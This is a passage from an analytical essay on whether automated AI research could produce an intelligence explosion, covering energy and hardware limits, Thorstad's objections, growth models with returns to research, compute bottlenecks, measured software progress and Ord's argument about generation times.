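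Money also can't always buy the equipment in time. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projected that, under governments' stated policies, the world's data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030. That is about double the 485 they used in 2025, and AI accounts for roughly three quarters of the increase. The agency said that slow grid connections were limiting growth, as were shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging, the step that joins finished chips together and connects them to the rest of the computer. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support. Fitzgerald noted that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

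Electricity use is projected to grow about 16% a year, far below the 80% growth in spending. More energy-efficient chips can make up part of the difference, and some of the spending pays for buildings and power equipment that later chips will use. But spending can't grow this much faster than electricity use for many years without leaving computers idle.

If spending levelled off at $740 billion a year, companies would still buy more computing power each year as it became cheaper, but the growth would be much slower. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, for example, the computing power bought in a year doubles about every nine months when spending grows by 80% a year, and every two years when spending is constant. Rising budgets supply nearly two thirds of the faster growth.

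### Physical limits

The laws of physics rule out exponential growth in the use of material resources over very long periods. Sandberg points out that even space travel does not remove this limit, because nothing travels faster than light. In a time t, an expanding civilisation can reach at most a sphere whose radius is the speed of light times t, so the volume available to it grows only as t³. That volume grows by 3% a year after 100 years of expansion and by 0.3% a year after 1,000 years, so any constant percentage growth in resource use would eventually exceed it.

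This limit is certain but hardly matters for the next few decades, when nearly all computers will be on Earth or close to it. Growth would reach the limit of Earth's energy supply sooner. The sunlight that reaches the planet carries about 1.5 billion terawatt-hours a year, roughly 20 doublings above the projected use of data centres in 2030. Nobody could use all of it for computing, but if data centres' energy use grew by 16% a year, it would take until almost 2130 to reach that amount.

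Ordinary chips have less room to improve. Thorstad writes that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom. If engineers shrank them to the width of a single atom, which is probably impossible, 100 times as many would fit on a flat chip. That is less than seven doublings, or about 13 years at the pace of Moore's law. Even before that point, quantum effects make very small transistors unreliable, and packing more of them together makes a chip harder to cool. Engineers can still stack circuits in layers and design chips for particular tasks, but they have to find new methods instead of repeating the one that worked for fifty years.

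Knowledge may be less constrained than materials. Sandberg gives a physical limit of about 10^43 bits on the information that a one-kilogram, one-metre object can hold. A hard drive of about that weight holds a few hundred trillion bits, so the limit is about 95 doublings away. The number of useful facts about nature may also be finite, but nobody knows what that limit is.

### Thorstad's case

Thorstad turned these points into a general argument against what he calls the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he doubts that their intelligence will then grow fast enough, for long enough, to bear out the hypothesis.

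Thorstad first argues that sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth is an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, and that Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis doesn't meet that standard. Chalmers argued that Turing was only slightly more able than an average human, yet he designed a computer while the average human would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that the comparison confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

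Thorstad makes a similar reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described the rate of improvement as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making a machine a little more intelligent. Bostrom suggested that recalcitrance might stay low because, for example, a machine could read the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that more data improves machines but sees no reason to expect such gains to continue through many rounds of improvement. His caution seems justified, since rereading the same library would give a machine no new data.

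His main objection based on research is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the careless fish near the surface first. He considers the reply that machines would be better researchers, and agrees that they could cope more easily with the growing mass of existing knowledge. But he argues that good ideas would still get harder to find, whoever does the research.

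This is true, but growth need not slow as a result. A fishing fleet's catch can grow even as fish become scarcer, if each catch pays for enough new boats. In an intelligence explosion, discoveries increase the amount of research, so the outcome depends on whether research grows faster than the difficulty of making new discoveries. Falling productivity in human research doesn't show which would grow faster, because discoveries about chips did not produce new human researchers.

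His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Mining, building factories or generating electricity could be the slow tenth. A tenfold speedup would still be dramatic, fitting a decade of progress into a year. But it would happen once, and further acceleration would require speeding up the slow part.

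Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey in which Neil Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved at best linearly.

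Part of this result comes from the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a straight line in ratings is exponential growth in the odds. Thorstad wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible measure with consistent exponential growth. A year later METR supplied one, the length of the software tasks that AI systems could complete. The computing power behind those systems had also grown exponentially, so the measure does not answer the objection about cost, but it does show that performance can rise much faster than linearly.

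Thorstad says that his five reasons do not show an explosion to be physically impossible and only place a burden on those who predict one. Yet he also says it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false. His arguments support the first claim but not the second, because they are strong against a confident forecast of growth by many orders of magnitude but much weaker against growth of about a hundredfold.

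### Machines as an input

Research effort has grown slowly because it takes decades to raise and train a researcher. Machine researchers can be copied without that delay. Sandberg describes a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which machines replace human workers and factories produce enough machines to meet demand. The economy in the model then doubles in months instead of years, even without assuming faster technological progress. Hanson also expected the growing number of machines to quickly strain the supply of resources, leaving less for each machine.

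Solomonoff's 1985 model, which included copied researchers, reached infinity on a constant budget. It assumed that improving computers never gets harder, but we can correct this with the estimates of β. The next table uses his realistic case, in which the budget buys a tenth of a research community in the first year, but makes the growth rate of computing per dollar fall as computing improves. A community size of 100 means that people and machines together do 100 times as much research as people alone.

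| Rising difficulty | Years until the community reaches 100 | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| None (β = 0) | 10.9 | 11.0 |
| As for chip density (β = 0.2) | 14.0 | 14.6 |
| As for the whole economy (β = 3) | 133 | never |

The 18-fold rise in research effort that critics often cite against an intelligence explosion delays this one by less than four years. If research became harder as quickly as it does in the whole economy, the explosion would not happen. Duplicated work would not change the result for chips, because λ stays about five times as large as β whatever the value of λ. The table uses transistor density to approximate computing per dollar and keeps Solomonoff's assumption that research needs no new factories or waiting time. It therefore shows that the growing difficulty of chip research alone would not stop the explosion, though the cost and slowness of building hardware still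 might.

Jones also considered partial automation, in a model where companies reinvest part of a growing economy's output in more machines. If machines do a share α of research tasks, the steady growth rate becomes n/(β − α), where n is now the population growth rate. This rate rises as α approaches β, and when α reaches β, technology becomes infinite in finite time. In his example β is two thirds, so the explosion begins when machines do two thirds of the research tasks.

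That example is far more favourable than his own estimate for the economy. With β = 3, α can never reach β, because machines can't do more than all of the research. Fully automating research would raise the growth rate only from n/3 to n/2. An explosion is still possible if machines also do all the other work in the economy, since output would grow with the number of machines and pay for more of them. Output in the equations would then reach infinity even with β = 3. Jones adds that if there is a best possible technology, the economy would reach it in finite time and then grow exponentially by building more machines.

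He also gives a reason to distrust the partial version. Computers, microscopes and laboratory equipment have been automating research for a century, yet American growth has not sped up. One explanation is that tasks depend on one another, so the essential tasks that are hard to improve hold back progress. If so, automating the last few tasks could matter more than automating the first ninety per cent. This is an economic version of Thorstad's bottleneck.

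*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* raises the possibility that the ceilings on hardware are many orders of magnitude away, which would leave room for all of these processes. In the corrected version of Solomonoff's model, computing per dollar has to improve about 2,200-fold, or 11 doublings, for the community to grow a hundredfold. Shrinking flat silicon chips is unlikely to provide that many doublings by itself.

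Machines can also get more research out of existing chips by improving their software. If a better program does the same work with half the computing power, a data centre can run twice as many machine researchers without new factories, power stations or extra funding. The supply of machine research is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the software.

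## Self-improving software on a fixed stock of computers

Better software can run more machine researchers on the same chips. This is the main answer to the objection that no input can grow exponentially for long, but it applies only once machines do the research themselves.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the process with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers write them in a month and a half. The doubling after that takes 4.5 papers, which four researchers write in just over a month. If each doubling keeps taking 1.5 times as many papers as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

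If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Eth and Davidson call this slowdown a "fizzle". Every generation of software still produces a better one, as Good's argument requires, but research gets harder too quickly for an explosion.

### The threshold

Jones's equation gives the general condition:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β).

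A is now the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research it gets out of a given computer. L is the amount of research labour, and δ sets its productivity. As before, λ allows for duplicated work and β for rising difficulty. If machines do all the research, L equals the number of computers, C, multiplied by A. Substituting C·A for L gives

dA/dt = δ·(C·A)^λ·A^(1−β) = (δ·C^λ)·A^(1+λ−β).

When C is fixed, the bracket is a constant, so this is the power law of the first section with the growth exponent p = 1 + λ − β. Growth reaches infinity in finite time if p is above 1, which happens when λ is greater than β. The usual way to write this condition is r > 1, where

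r = λ/β.

This ratio, r = λ/β, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, known as the returns to research. It follows from Jones's formula for steady growth, in which technology grows λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers. If r is exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially. If r is below 1, efficiency keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

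The number of computers affects only the bracket. With λ = 1, buying twice as many computers halves every doubling time but leaves r unchanged, so a single large purchase can't turn a fizzle into an explosion.

Each time A doubles, the time needed for the next doubling is multiplied by 2^(β−λ). In the table, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a month. All times are in days.

| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 | r = 3 |
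|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 41 | 30 | 26 | 19 |
| Third | 55 | 30 | 22 | 12 |
| Fourth | 74 | 30 | 19 | 7.6 |
| Fifth | 100 | 30 | 16 | 4.8 |
| Tenth | 441 | 30 | 7.2 | 0.5 |
| First ten together | 1,626 | 304 | 164 | 81 |
| Infinitely many | never | never | 206 | 82 |

With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. With r = 1.3, each takes 15% less time, and the model reaches infinity in just under seven months.

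Software progress can be fast even if it eventually fizzles. At r = 0.7, efficiency rises 32-fold (five doublings) in 300 days, which Forethought compares, very roughly, to a year's improvement in the best AI systems of 2025 from software, hardware and spending combined. At r = 1.3, the same improvement takes 113 days. The gap becomes dramatic only later, with ten doublings taking four and a half years at r = 0.7 and five and a half months at r = 1.3.

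Duplicated work makes both acceleration and deceleration more gradual. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 1.3, the model takes 13 months to reach infinity instead of seven. The one-month starting point also depends on a guess about λ. Eth and Davidson estimated that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months with human researchers, and that full automation might cut this to a month or two. They expected machines to do orders of magnitude more research than people. If a thousandfold increase in labour makes progress only six times faster, λ is about 0.26. With that value and r = 1.3, the model takes two years to reach infinity. Eth and Davidson acknowledged that their graph of growth after automation ignores duplicated work.

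### Yudkowsky and Hanson

The question of returns was debated before these estimates were made. In 2008, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated whether a single AI project could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky thought it could, because an AI that rewrites its own program can also improve its ability to rewrite it. Hanson expected growth to be spread across the economy, since most progress comes from many small innovations that firms trade and copy. As one example, he cited Douglas Engelbart's laboratory, which built computer tools in the 1960s partly to help it build better ones. The laboratory invented the mouse, but its tools did not lead to runaway progress.

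In his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky asked, in economic terms, how much more intelligence a mind gains by investing its intelligence in improving itself. He argued that the growth of human ancestors' brains is evidence against steeply diminishing returns, because natural selection kept favouring larger brains. This evidence is indirect at best, because it concerns how much a larger brain benefited its owner, and no ancestor used one to design the next.

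Hanson's objection is mostly about who would own the improvements, which r does not determine. If companies share their software, the whole industry's computers contribute to one feedback loop. A company that keeps its software secret has its own loop, with fewer computers and fewer ideas. Either loop can have an r above or below 1, but a company can get far ahead of the others only if it keeps its software secret.

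### Estimates of r

The ratio r also describes human research, so it can be estimated before research is automated. If efficiency doubles twice while cumulative research effort doubles once, r is 2. Research effort is hard to measure, and the research group Epoch AI used the number of researchers in a field as a proxy. Forethought collected these central estimates from Epoch AI's work.

| Field | Estimate of r |
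|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, by data needed | 1.6 |
| Testing whether logical formulas can be true | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson considered computer vision the most relevant of these to advanced AI. The uncertainty range for its r is 0.8 to 2.4, which allows for either a fizzle or an explosion. The estimate also measures how efficiently a system can be trained, whereas the number of machine researchers depends on how efficiently it can be run. Preliminary work at Epoch suggested that r was at least as high for language models.

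A broader comparison gave a higher value of r. In a study of many kinds of computing, the median algorithm became 28% more efficient a year on large problems. Employment in programming and the number of computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which makes r about 4. Eth and Davidson advised being especially skeptical of this estimate. Most programmers don't work on improving algorithms, and nobody knows whether the number who do grew at the same rate.

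They then adjusted the estimates by judgment. Better training methods combine with better ways of using a trained model, such as letting it call other programs, and this might raise r by a factor of up to two. Software also gives AI systems new abilities that measures of efficiency don't capture, which might double r again. Their best guess for r was therefore about 1 to 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers on a fixed stock of computers would lack the growing supply that past researchers had.

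At r = 0.5 each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at r = 2 the model reaches infinity in about 104 days if the first doubling takes a month. The adjustments are large enough to move the vision estimate across the threshold, so the answer depends more on judgment than on the measurements.

Eth and Davidson accepted that r must eventually fall to zero, because a fixed set of computers can do only so much. They saw no reason for that limit to lie just above the level of the first machines able to replace human researchers. Training those machines will probably take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests that much more efficient learning is possible. This is a reasonable argument that software will still have room to improve, but r can fall below 1 long before software reaches the limit.

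### Experiments need computers

The strongest case against a software explosion is that AI researchers have to test their ideas as well as think of them. They test ideas by training models on computers, so a million machine researchers sharing the same computers might spend most of their time waiting to use them.

How much this matters depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing and companies respond by using 2% more computing per researcher, σ is 2. If they don't change the mix, σ is 0, and the two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers.

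A standard formula combines computing for experiments, K, with research labour, L:

F = (γ·K^ρ + (1−γ)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

F is the effective amount of research, and γ is the weight given to computing. If σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ·L^(1−γ). In the next table, K and L have equal weight and both start at 1, and only labour, L, increases.

| Labour multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
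|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 10 | 32 | 330 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 24 | 1,000 | 320,000 |
| Limit | 2 | 32 | none | none |

For any σ below 1, no amount of labour can raise research effort above a certain ceiling. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses the case in the σ = 0.83 column, where ρ is −0.2. In that case, an unlimited supply of AI researchers, however capable, would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

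Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how this affects the threshold. If σ is above 1, an explosion still requires r > 1, because labour can eventually do nearly all the work. If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 when computing and labour have equal weight. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that percentage improvements get easier to find as software improves. They considered this implausible, because human researchers alone would then already produce an explosion.

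Past data can also mislead in the middle case, where σ is 1. Suppose the weights are equal, and computing for experiments doubled eight times while the number of researchers doubled once (invented figures). Effective research would then have doubled 4.5 times. If software efficiency doubled 1.4 times, someone who counted only researchers would report an r of 1.4 and predict an explosion. The true r would be 0.31, below this case's threshold of 2.

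### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four AI companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years, and the companies responded by using far more computing per employee. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58. On this estimate, thought substitutes easily for computing, and a software explosion is possible.

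Their second model counts experiments instead of computing power. It assumes that researchers have to test ideas on AI models close in size to the largest ones. The largest models grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even as computing became cheaper. The estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero implies that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

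Even with the larger of the two margins of error that Whitfill and Wu give, each estimate is more than two standard errors from 1, on opposite sides, so chance alone doesn't explain the disagreement. The answer depends on whether researchers need computing power in general or experiments near the frontier.

The data are too weak to settle which model is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second model, because it makes the number of possible frontier experiments constant over the whole period. The headcounts also include staff who do no research. The first model has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs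 to the calculation should have made no difference to σ, and it changed the result completely.

### Ways around the bottleneck

Part of Forethought's reply to the bottleneck objection was that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If improved methods let a laptop train a model as good as GPT-3, an early large language model, anyone with a laptop can run experiments at that scale. This reply works if useful experiments stay the same size, but it fails in Whitfill and Wu's second model, where a company that trains more efficiently also trains more capable models and its experiments have to grow to match. The number of frontier experiments it can run then depends on how it divides its computers between research and training, not on how efficient its software is.

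Researchers can also experiment on small models and extrapolate. OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed thousandfold reduction in the computing power that experiments need speeds up progress only once, and doesn't change the condition for an explosion unless machines keep getting better at extrapolating.

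Some evidence also suggests that this shortcut works less well for the most valuable discoveries. Josephson reported in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale are roughly those that take the most computing to find and test. A small experiment may miss them, much as Fairthorne's small networks could mislead Good.

Other replies rely on using experiments better. Machine researchers could remove bugs before a run, stop it once the result was clear and study the results in more depth. They could also concentrate on methods that need little computing, such as better instructions for a trained model. These savings are plausible, since people waste many experiments. But a laboratory that wastes nine tenths of its experiments can gain at most a factor of ten by eliminating that waste.

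The ratio of computing power to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude, which is a further reason to doubt a severe bottleneck. A σ well below 1 would probably have nearly stopped progress at one extreme or the other. This argument is weaker if the scarce input is experiments near the frontier, since their number has changed much less.

Davidson's ceiling would prevent the infinity but still allow a burst of progress. If unlimited machine labour made research 30 times faster than in 2025, when software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and r were 1.4 with no duplicated work, the first doubling would take six days. Each later doubling would take 64% longer than the one before, because extra labour could no longer offset the rising difficulty. The first five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, would take about three and a half months, and the first ten would take more than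 three and a half years.

Training each new system also takes time, which limits the pace even if r is well above 1.

### Partial automation

The threshold r > 1 assumes that machines can do every part of AI research. Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, two of the best models of the time, and reported in *Our latest work* (November 2026) that none met its standard for an employee. While people still have to do part of the research, a shortage of people, as well as of experiments, limits the gains from cheaper machine labour.

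Better software can ease that shortage by doing more kinds of work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates this effect from that of getting more work out of each unit of computing. In its model, a 1% improvement in technology raises the research AI does per unit of computing by η% and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%.

The second effect matters because of the kind of bottleneck Thorstad described. Suppose research needs every task in fixed proportions and machine labour is already plentiful. Research runs ten times as fast as when people did everything if they still have to do a tenth of the tasks, and twenty times as fast if they have to do a twentieth. More machine labour doesn't speed it up further. In this case research grows as A^μ, so an explosion requires μ·r to be greater than 1. An r of 1.3 is enough if μ is 1 but not if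 μ is 0.5.

The paper leaves experiments out of its model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes them and lists four possible bottlenecks: human labour, computing for experiments, computing for running AI researchers, and computing for training. In its model, algorithms affect further progress both directly and by making AI systems more capable, and a shortage of any of the four can weaken the second effect. A company that relieves one shortage may therefore be held back by another.

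### Adding hardware and money

In reality the stock of computers would not stay fixed. Suppose that every 1% improvement in software earns enough to buy 0.5% more computers. Labour then grows as A^1.5 instead of A, and the threshold falls from r = 1 to r = 2/3. An r of 0.7, which gives a fizzle on fixed hardware, now gives a mild explosion in which each doubling takes 5% less time than the last.

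In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extended this idea to an economy with several kinds of research. Progress in one, such as software, raises productivity in others, such as chip design, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Like Eth and Davidson, they treated the explosion as conditional, whereas Good had thought it certain.

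In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, they assumed that machines do all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The model reached a singularity within six years. They also found that bottlenecks don't prevent this if machines take over further tasks fast enough. The six-year result depends on the whole economy, including additional machines and money, so it doesn't show that software alone would explode.

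Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each feedback loop, working by itself, would keep progress accelerating: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These odds are judgments rather than calculated results. People who take the explosion seriously thus regard the software loop as the least certain of the three, though it is potentially the quickest.

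### Measurements of software progress

AI software has improved quickly. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Ho and colleagues estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year.

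The estimate by Ho and colleagues separates better algorithms from larger training runs, but doesn't separate the contribution of machine researchers from that of more people and more experiments. Sixfold growth is 2.6 doublings a year, and r is that number divided by the yearly doublings of research effort, so r depends heavily on what counts as effort. According to Epoch AI, spending on computing was growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic in late 2026. The table adds an invented figure of 40% growth in the number of researchers, and its last row also assumes that computing per dollar doubles every two years.

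| Measure of research effort | Yearly growth | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers | 1.4-fold | 5.3 |
| Spending on computing, as at OpenAI | 3-fold | 1.6 |
| Spending on computing, as at Anthropic | 4-fold | 1.3 |
| Computing power bought at Anthropic's rate of spending | 5.7-fold | 1.0 |

The calculation is crude because it compares two companies' budgets with an estimate for AI in general. But every row uses the same sixfold progress, so the range from 5.3 to 1.0 comes entirely from the choice of input.

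Prices are a less direct measure. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Cheaper chips and lower profit margins also reduce that cost, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of software, let alone feedback. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that vary widely. One study found prices falling between tenfold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Another found the cost of solving a problem falling 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. To isolate software, Gundlach and his co-authors looked only at open models, which reduces the effect of changing profit margins, and divided out the falling price of hardware. This left an efficiency gain of about threefold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

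Feedback with r above 1 should make progress speed up, so an acceleration would be more interesting than a high rate. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly its base models predict unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. A feedback loop might look like this, and AI was by then doing a growing share of the research. But spending on computing was also rising steeply, and one or two unusually good ideas could produce an acceleration too. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of its four measures of ability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These were a particular invention that people could have made without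 AI doing any of the research.

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, even though some advanced the frontier. This is good evidence against the view that AI improves mainly because companies train ever larger models. Rising inputs could still be the cause, because a company can keep its training runs modest and spend the extra computing on experiments. Kaplan called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

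A more direct approach is to estimate how much AI speeds up the researchers who use it. METR (2026) cites self-reported productivity gains of about fourfold, from the system card for Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, and about twofold, from METR's own study. Anthropic and METR both urge great caution about these figures. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued that this increase implies a gain above twofold for individual researchers under standard economic assumptions. Producing much more code doesn't speed up the rest of research to the same extent.

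If these gains are real, machines already contribute a substantial part of research effort. Dividing the progress of 2026 by the growth in human researchers would then overestimate r, because it would credit people with work that machines did.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that the data and assumptions behind this debate are shakier than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them. An experiment could give similar research teams the same problem but different amounts of computing. If a team with a tenth of the computers but twice the researchers did about as well, extra thought could replace many experiments. If it fell far behind, and kept falling behind as it added researchers, computing would be a real bottleneck. The experiment would have to include models near the frontier, where Whitfill and Wu's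 two estimates disagree, and few organisations have enough computers for that.

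## How the time needed for each round of improvement limits growth

Better software speeds up research only once people use it. A company that finds a better way to train AI models has to train a new model before that model can help with the research, and a better chip design doesn't help until a factory has made the chips. Most of the growth equations since 1985 leave out this delay. Under dx/dt = 0.1x², for example, every gain in x speeds up the next one immediately.

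Good had described a series of machines, each designing its successor. In August 2026, Toby Ord of Oxford University put this series back into the mathematics in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He calls the time from one machine to its successor the generation time, a term biologists use for populations. He argues that an intelligence explosion can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

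### Rounds of fixed length

The equation dx/dt = x², starting from x = 1, reaches infinity at time 1. The version in rounds is

x(n+1) = x(n) + x(n)²,

where x(n) is the machine's ability after n rounds. The first five rounds give 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. If each round lasts one unit of time, the continuous curve becomes infinite just as the first round ends, when x is only 2.

Once x is large, each round roughly squares it, which doubles the number of digits. The logarithm of x therefore grows exponentially, and x grows as a double exponential. But x can't become infinite, because only finitely many rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. This holds however large the gains are. For example, if x gains e^x in each round, it passes 3 × 10^19 in the third round and has more than 10^19 digits after the fourth.

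With continuous feedback, only a narrow class of growth laws, such as x ln x, is faster than exponential without reaching a singularity. If each round of improvement takes a fixed time, no growth law reaches a singularity, even when it is faster than exponential. Ord therefore considers faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity the default for self-improving machines.

Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also happens in rounds, as Ord points out. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to return, so the volume rises in steps. People often don't hear such short steps, and a continuous equation describes the howl well enough. The next table shows the effect of longer steps. In each column, x grows by 0.1x² a year, either continuously, in four rounds a year or in one round a year.

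| Year | Continuous | Three-month rounds | One-year rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 10 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| 10 | infinite | 15 | 6.1 |
| 11 | none | 149 | 9.9 |
| 12 | none | 470 billion | 20 |
| 16 | none | a number with 660,000 digits | 26 million |

In the three-month column, x never becomes infinite, but it still passes a million less than two years after the continuous curve becomes infinite. One-year rounds postpone the first million by six years, which would still do little to reassure someone who feared the original curve.

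### Rounds that get shorter

If machines took over the research behind Moore's law, each doubling of computer speed would also double the speed of the researchers. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on, as in Chalmers's "speed explosion", and infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Ord credits the idea to Solomonoff's 1985 model. The eleventh doubling would take 17 hours. The twentieth would take two minutes, and in that time the machines would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips.

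Ord proves a theorem that covers every series of this kind. If every round brings some gain, x becomes infinite on a finite date exactly when two conditions hold:

1. The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time.
2. The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

If the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains in x add up to infinity, every round finishes within that total time, and by then x has passed every level. If the lengths add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so x is finite on that date. If the gains add up to a finite total, x stays below a ceiling however many rounds there are.

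Ord names the condition on the lengths of the rounds after Zeno, the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how a runner can complete infinitely many ever shorter stretches. The lengths can shrink towards zero and still fail to meet this condition. In the next table, the nth round takes either 1/n years or 1/2^n years.

| Rounds completed | Years needed, rounds of 1/n | Years needed, rounds of 1/2^n |
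|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | just under 1 |
| 1 million | 14.4 | just under 1 |
| Infinitely many | never | 1 |

Suppose each round of improvement doubles x. If the nth round takes 1/2^n years, x becomes infinite after one year. If the nth round takes 1/n years, x grows as a double exponential, because the number of completed rounds itself grows exponentially.

The condition on the gains is much easier to meet. Adding the same amount in every round is enough, or even 1/n in the nth round. But no gain is large enough to make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases.

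In one process, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies x by 2^x. Starting from 1, x goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then about 10^620 within 25 months, but it never becomes infinite. In the other, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly less, and adds just 1/n to x. Here x does become infinite, in about year 101, but one second earlier it is still only about 2,200. Whether a process has a singularity is therefore a very poor guide to how fast it grows at any size people might care about.

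Ord also warns against using the doubling time in place of the generation time. In the series 2, 6, 42, 1,806, each round takes the same amount of time but contains more doublings than the last. The average doubling time falls from a whole round in the first round to less than a tenth of a round in the fifth. It keeps shrinking towards zero, even though the series never reaches infinity.

### A shortest possible round

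*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that generation times almost certainly can't fall to zero, because every kind of improvement takes some minimum time. Any minimum, however short, rules out a singularity. Growth instead becomes linear if each round adds the same amount, or exponential if each round adds the same percentage.

Suppose every round doubles x, the first round takes a year, and each later round takes 10% less time than the one before. Without a minimum time per round, infinitely many rounds fit into ten years.

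| Shortest possible round | When rounds stop shortening | x at that point | x in year 10 | Growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | never | – | infinite | none |
| One month | year 9.2 | 17 million | 8.6 billion | 4,096-fold a year |
| Three months | year 7.7 | 16,384 | 8.4 million | 16-fold a year |
| One year | at the start | 1 | 1,024 | 2-fold a year |

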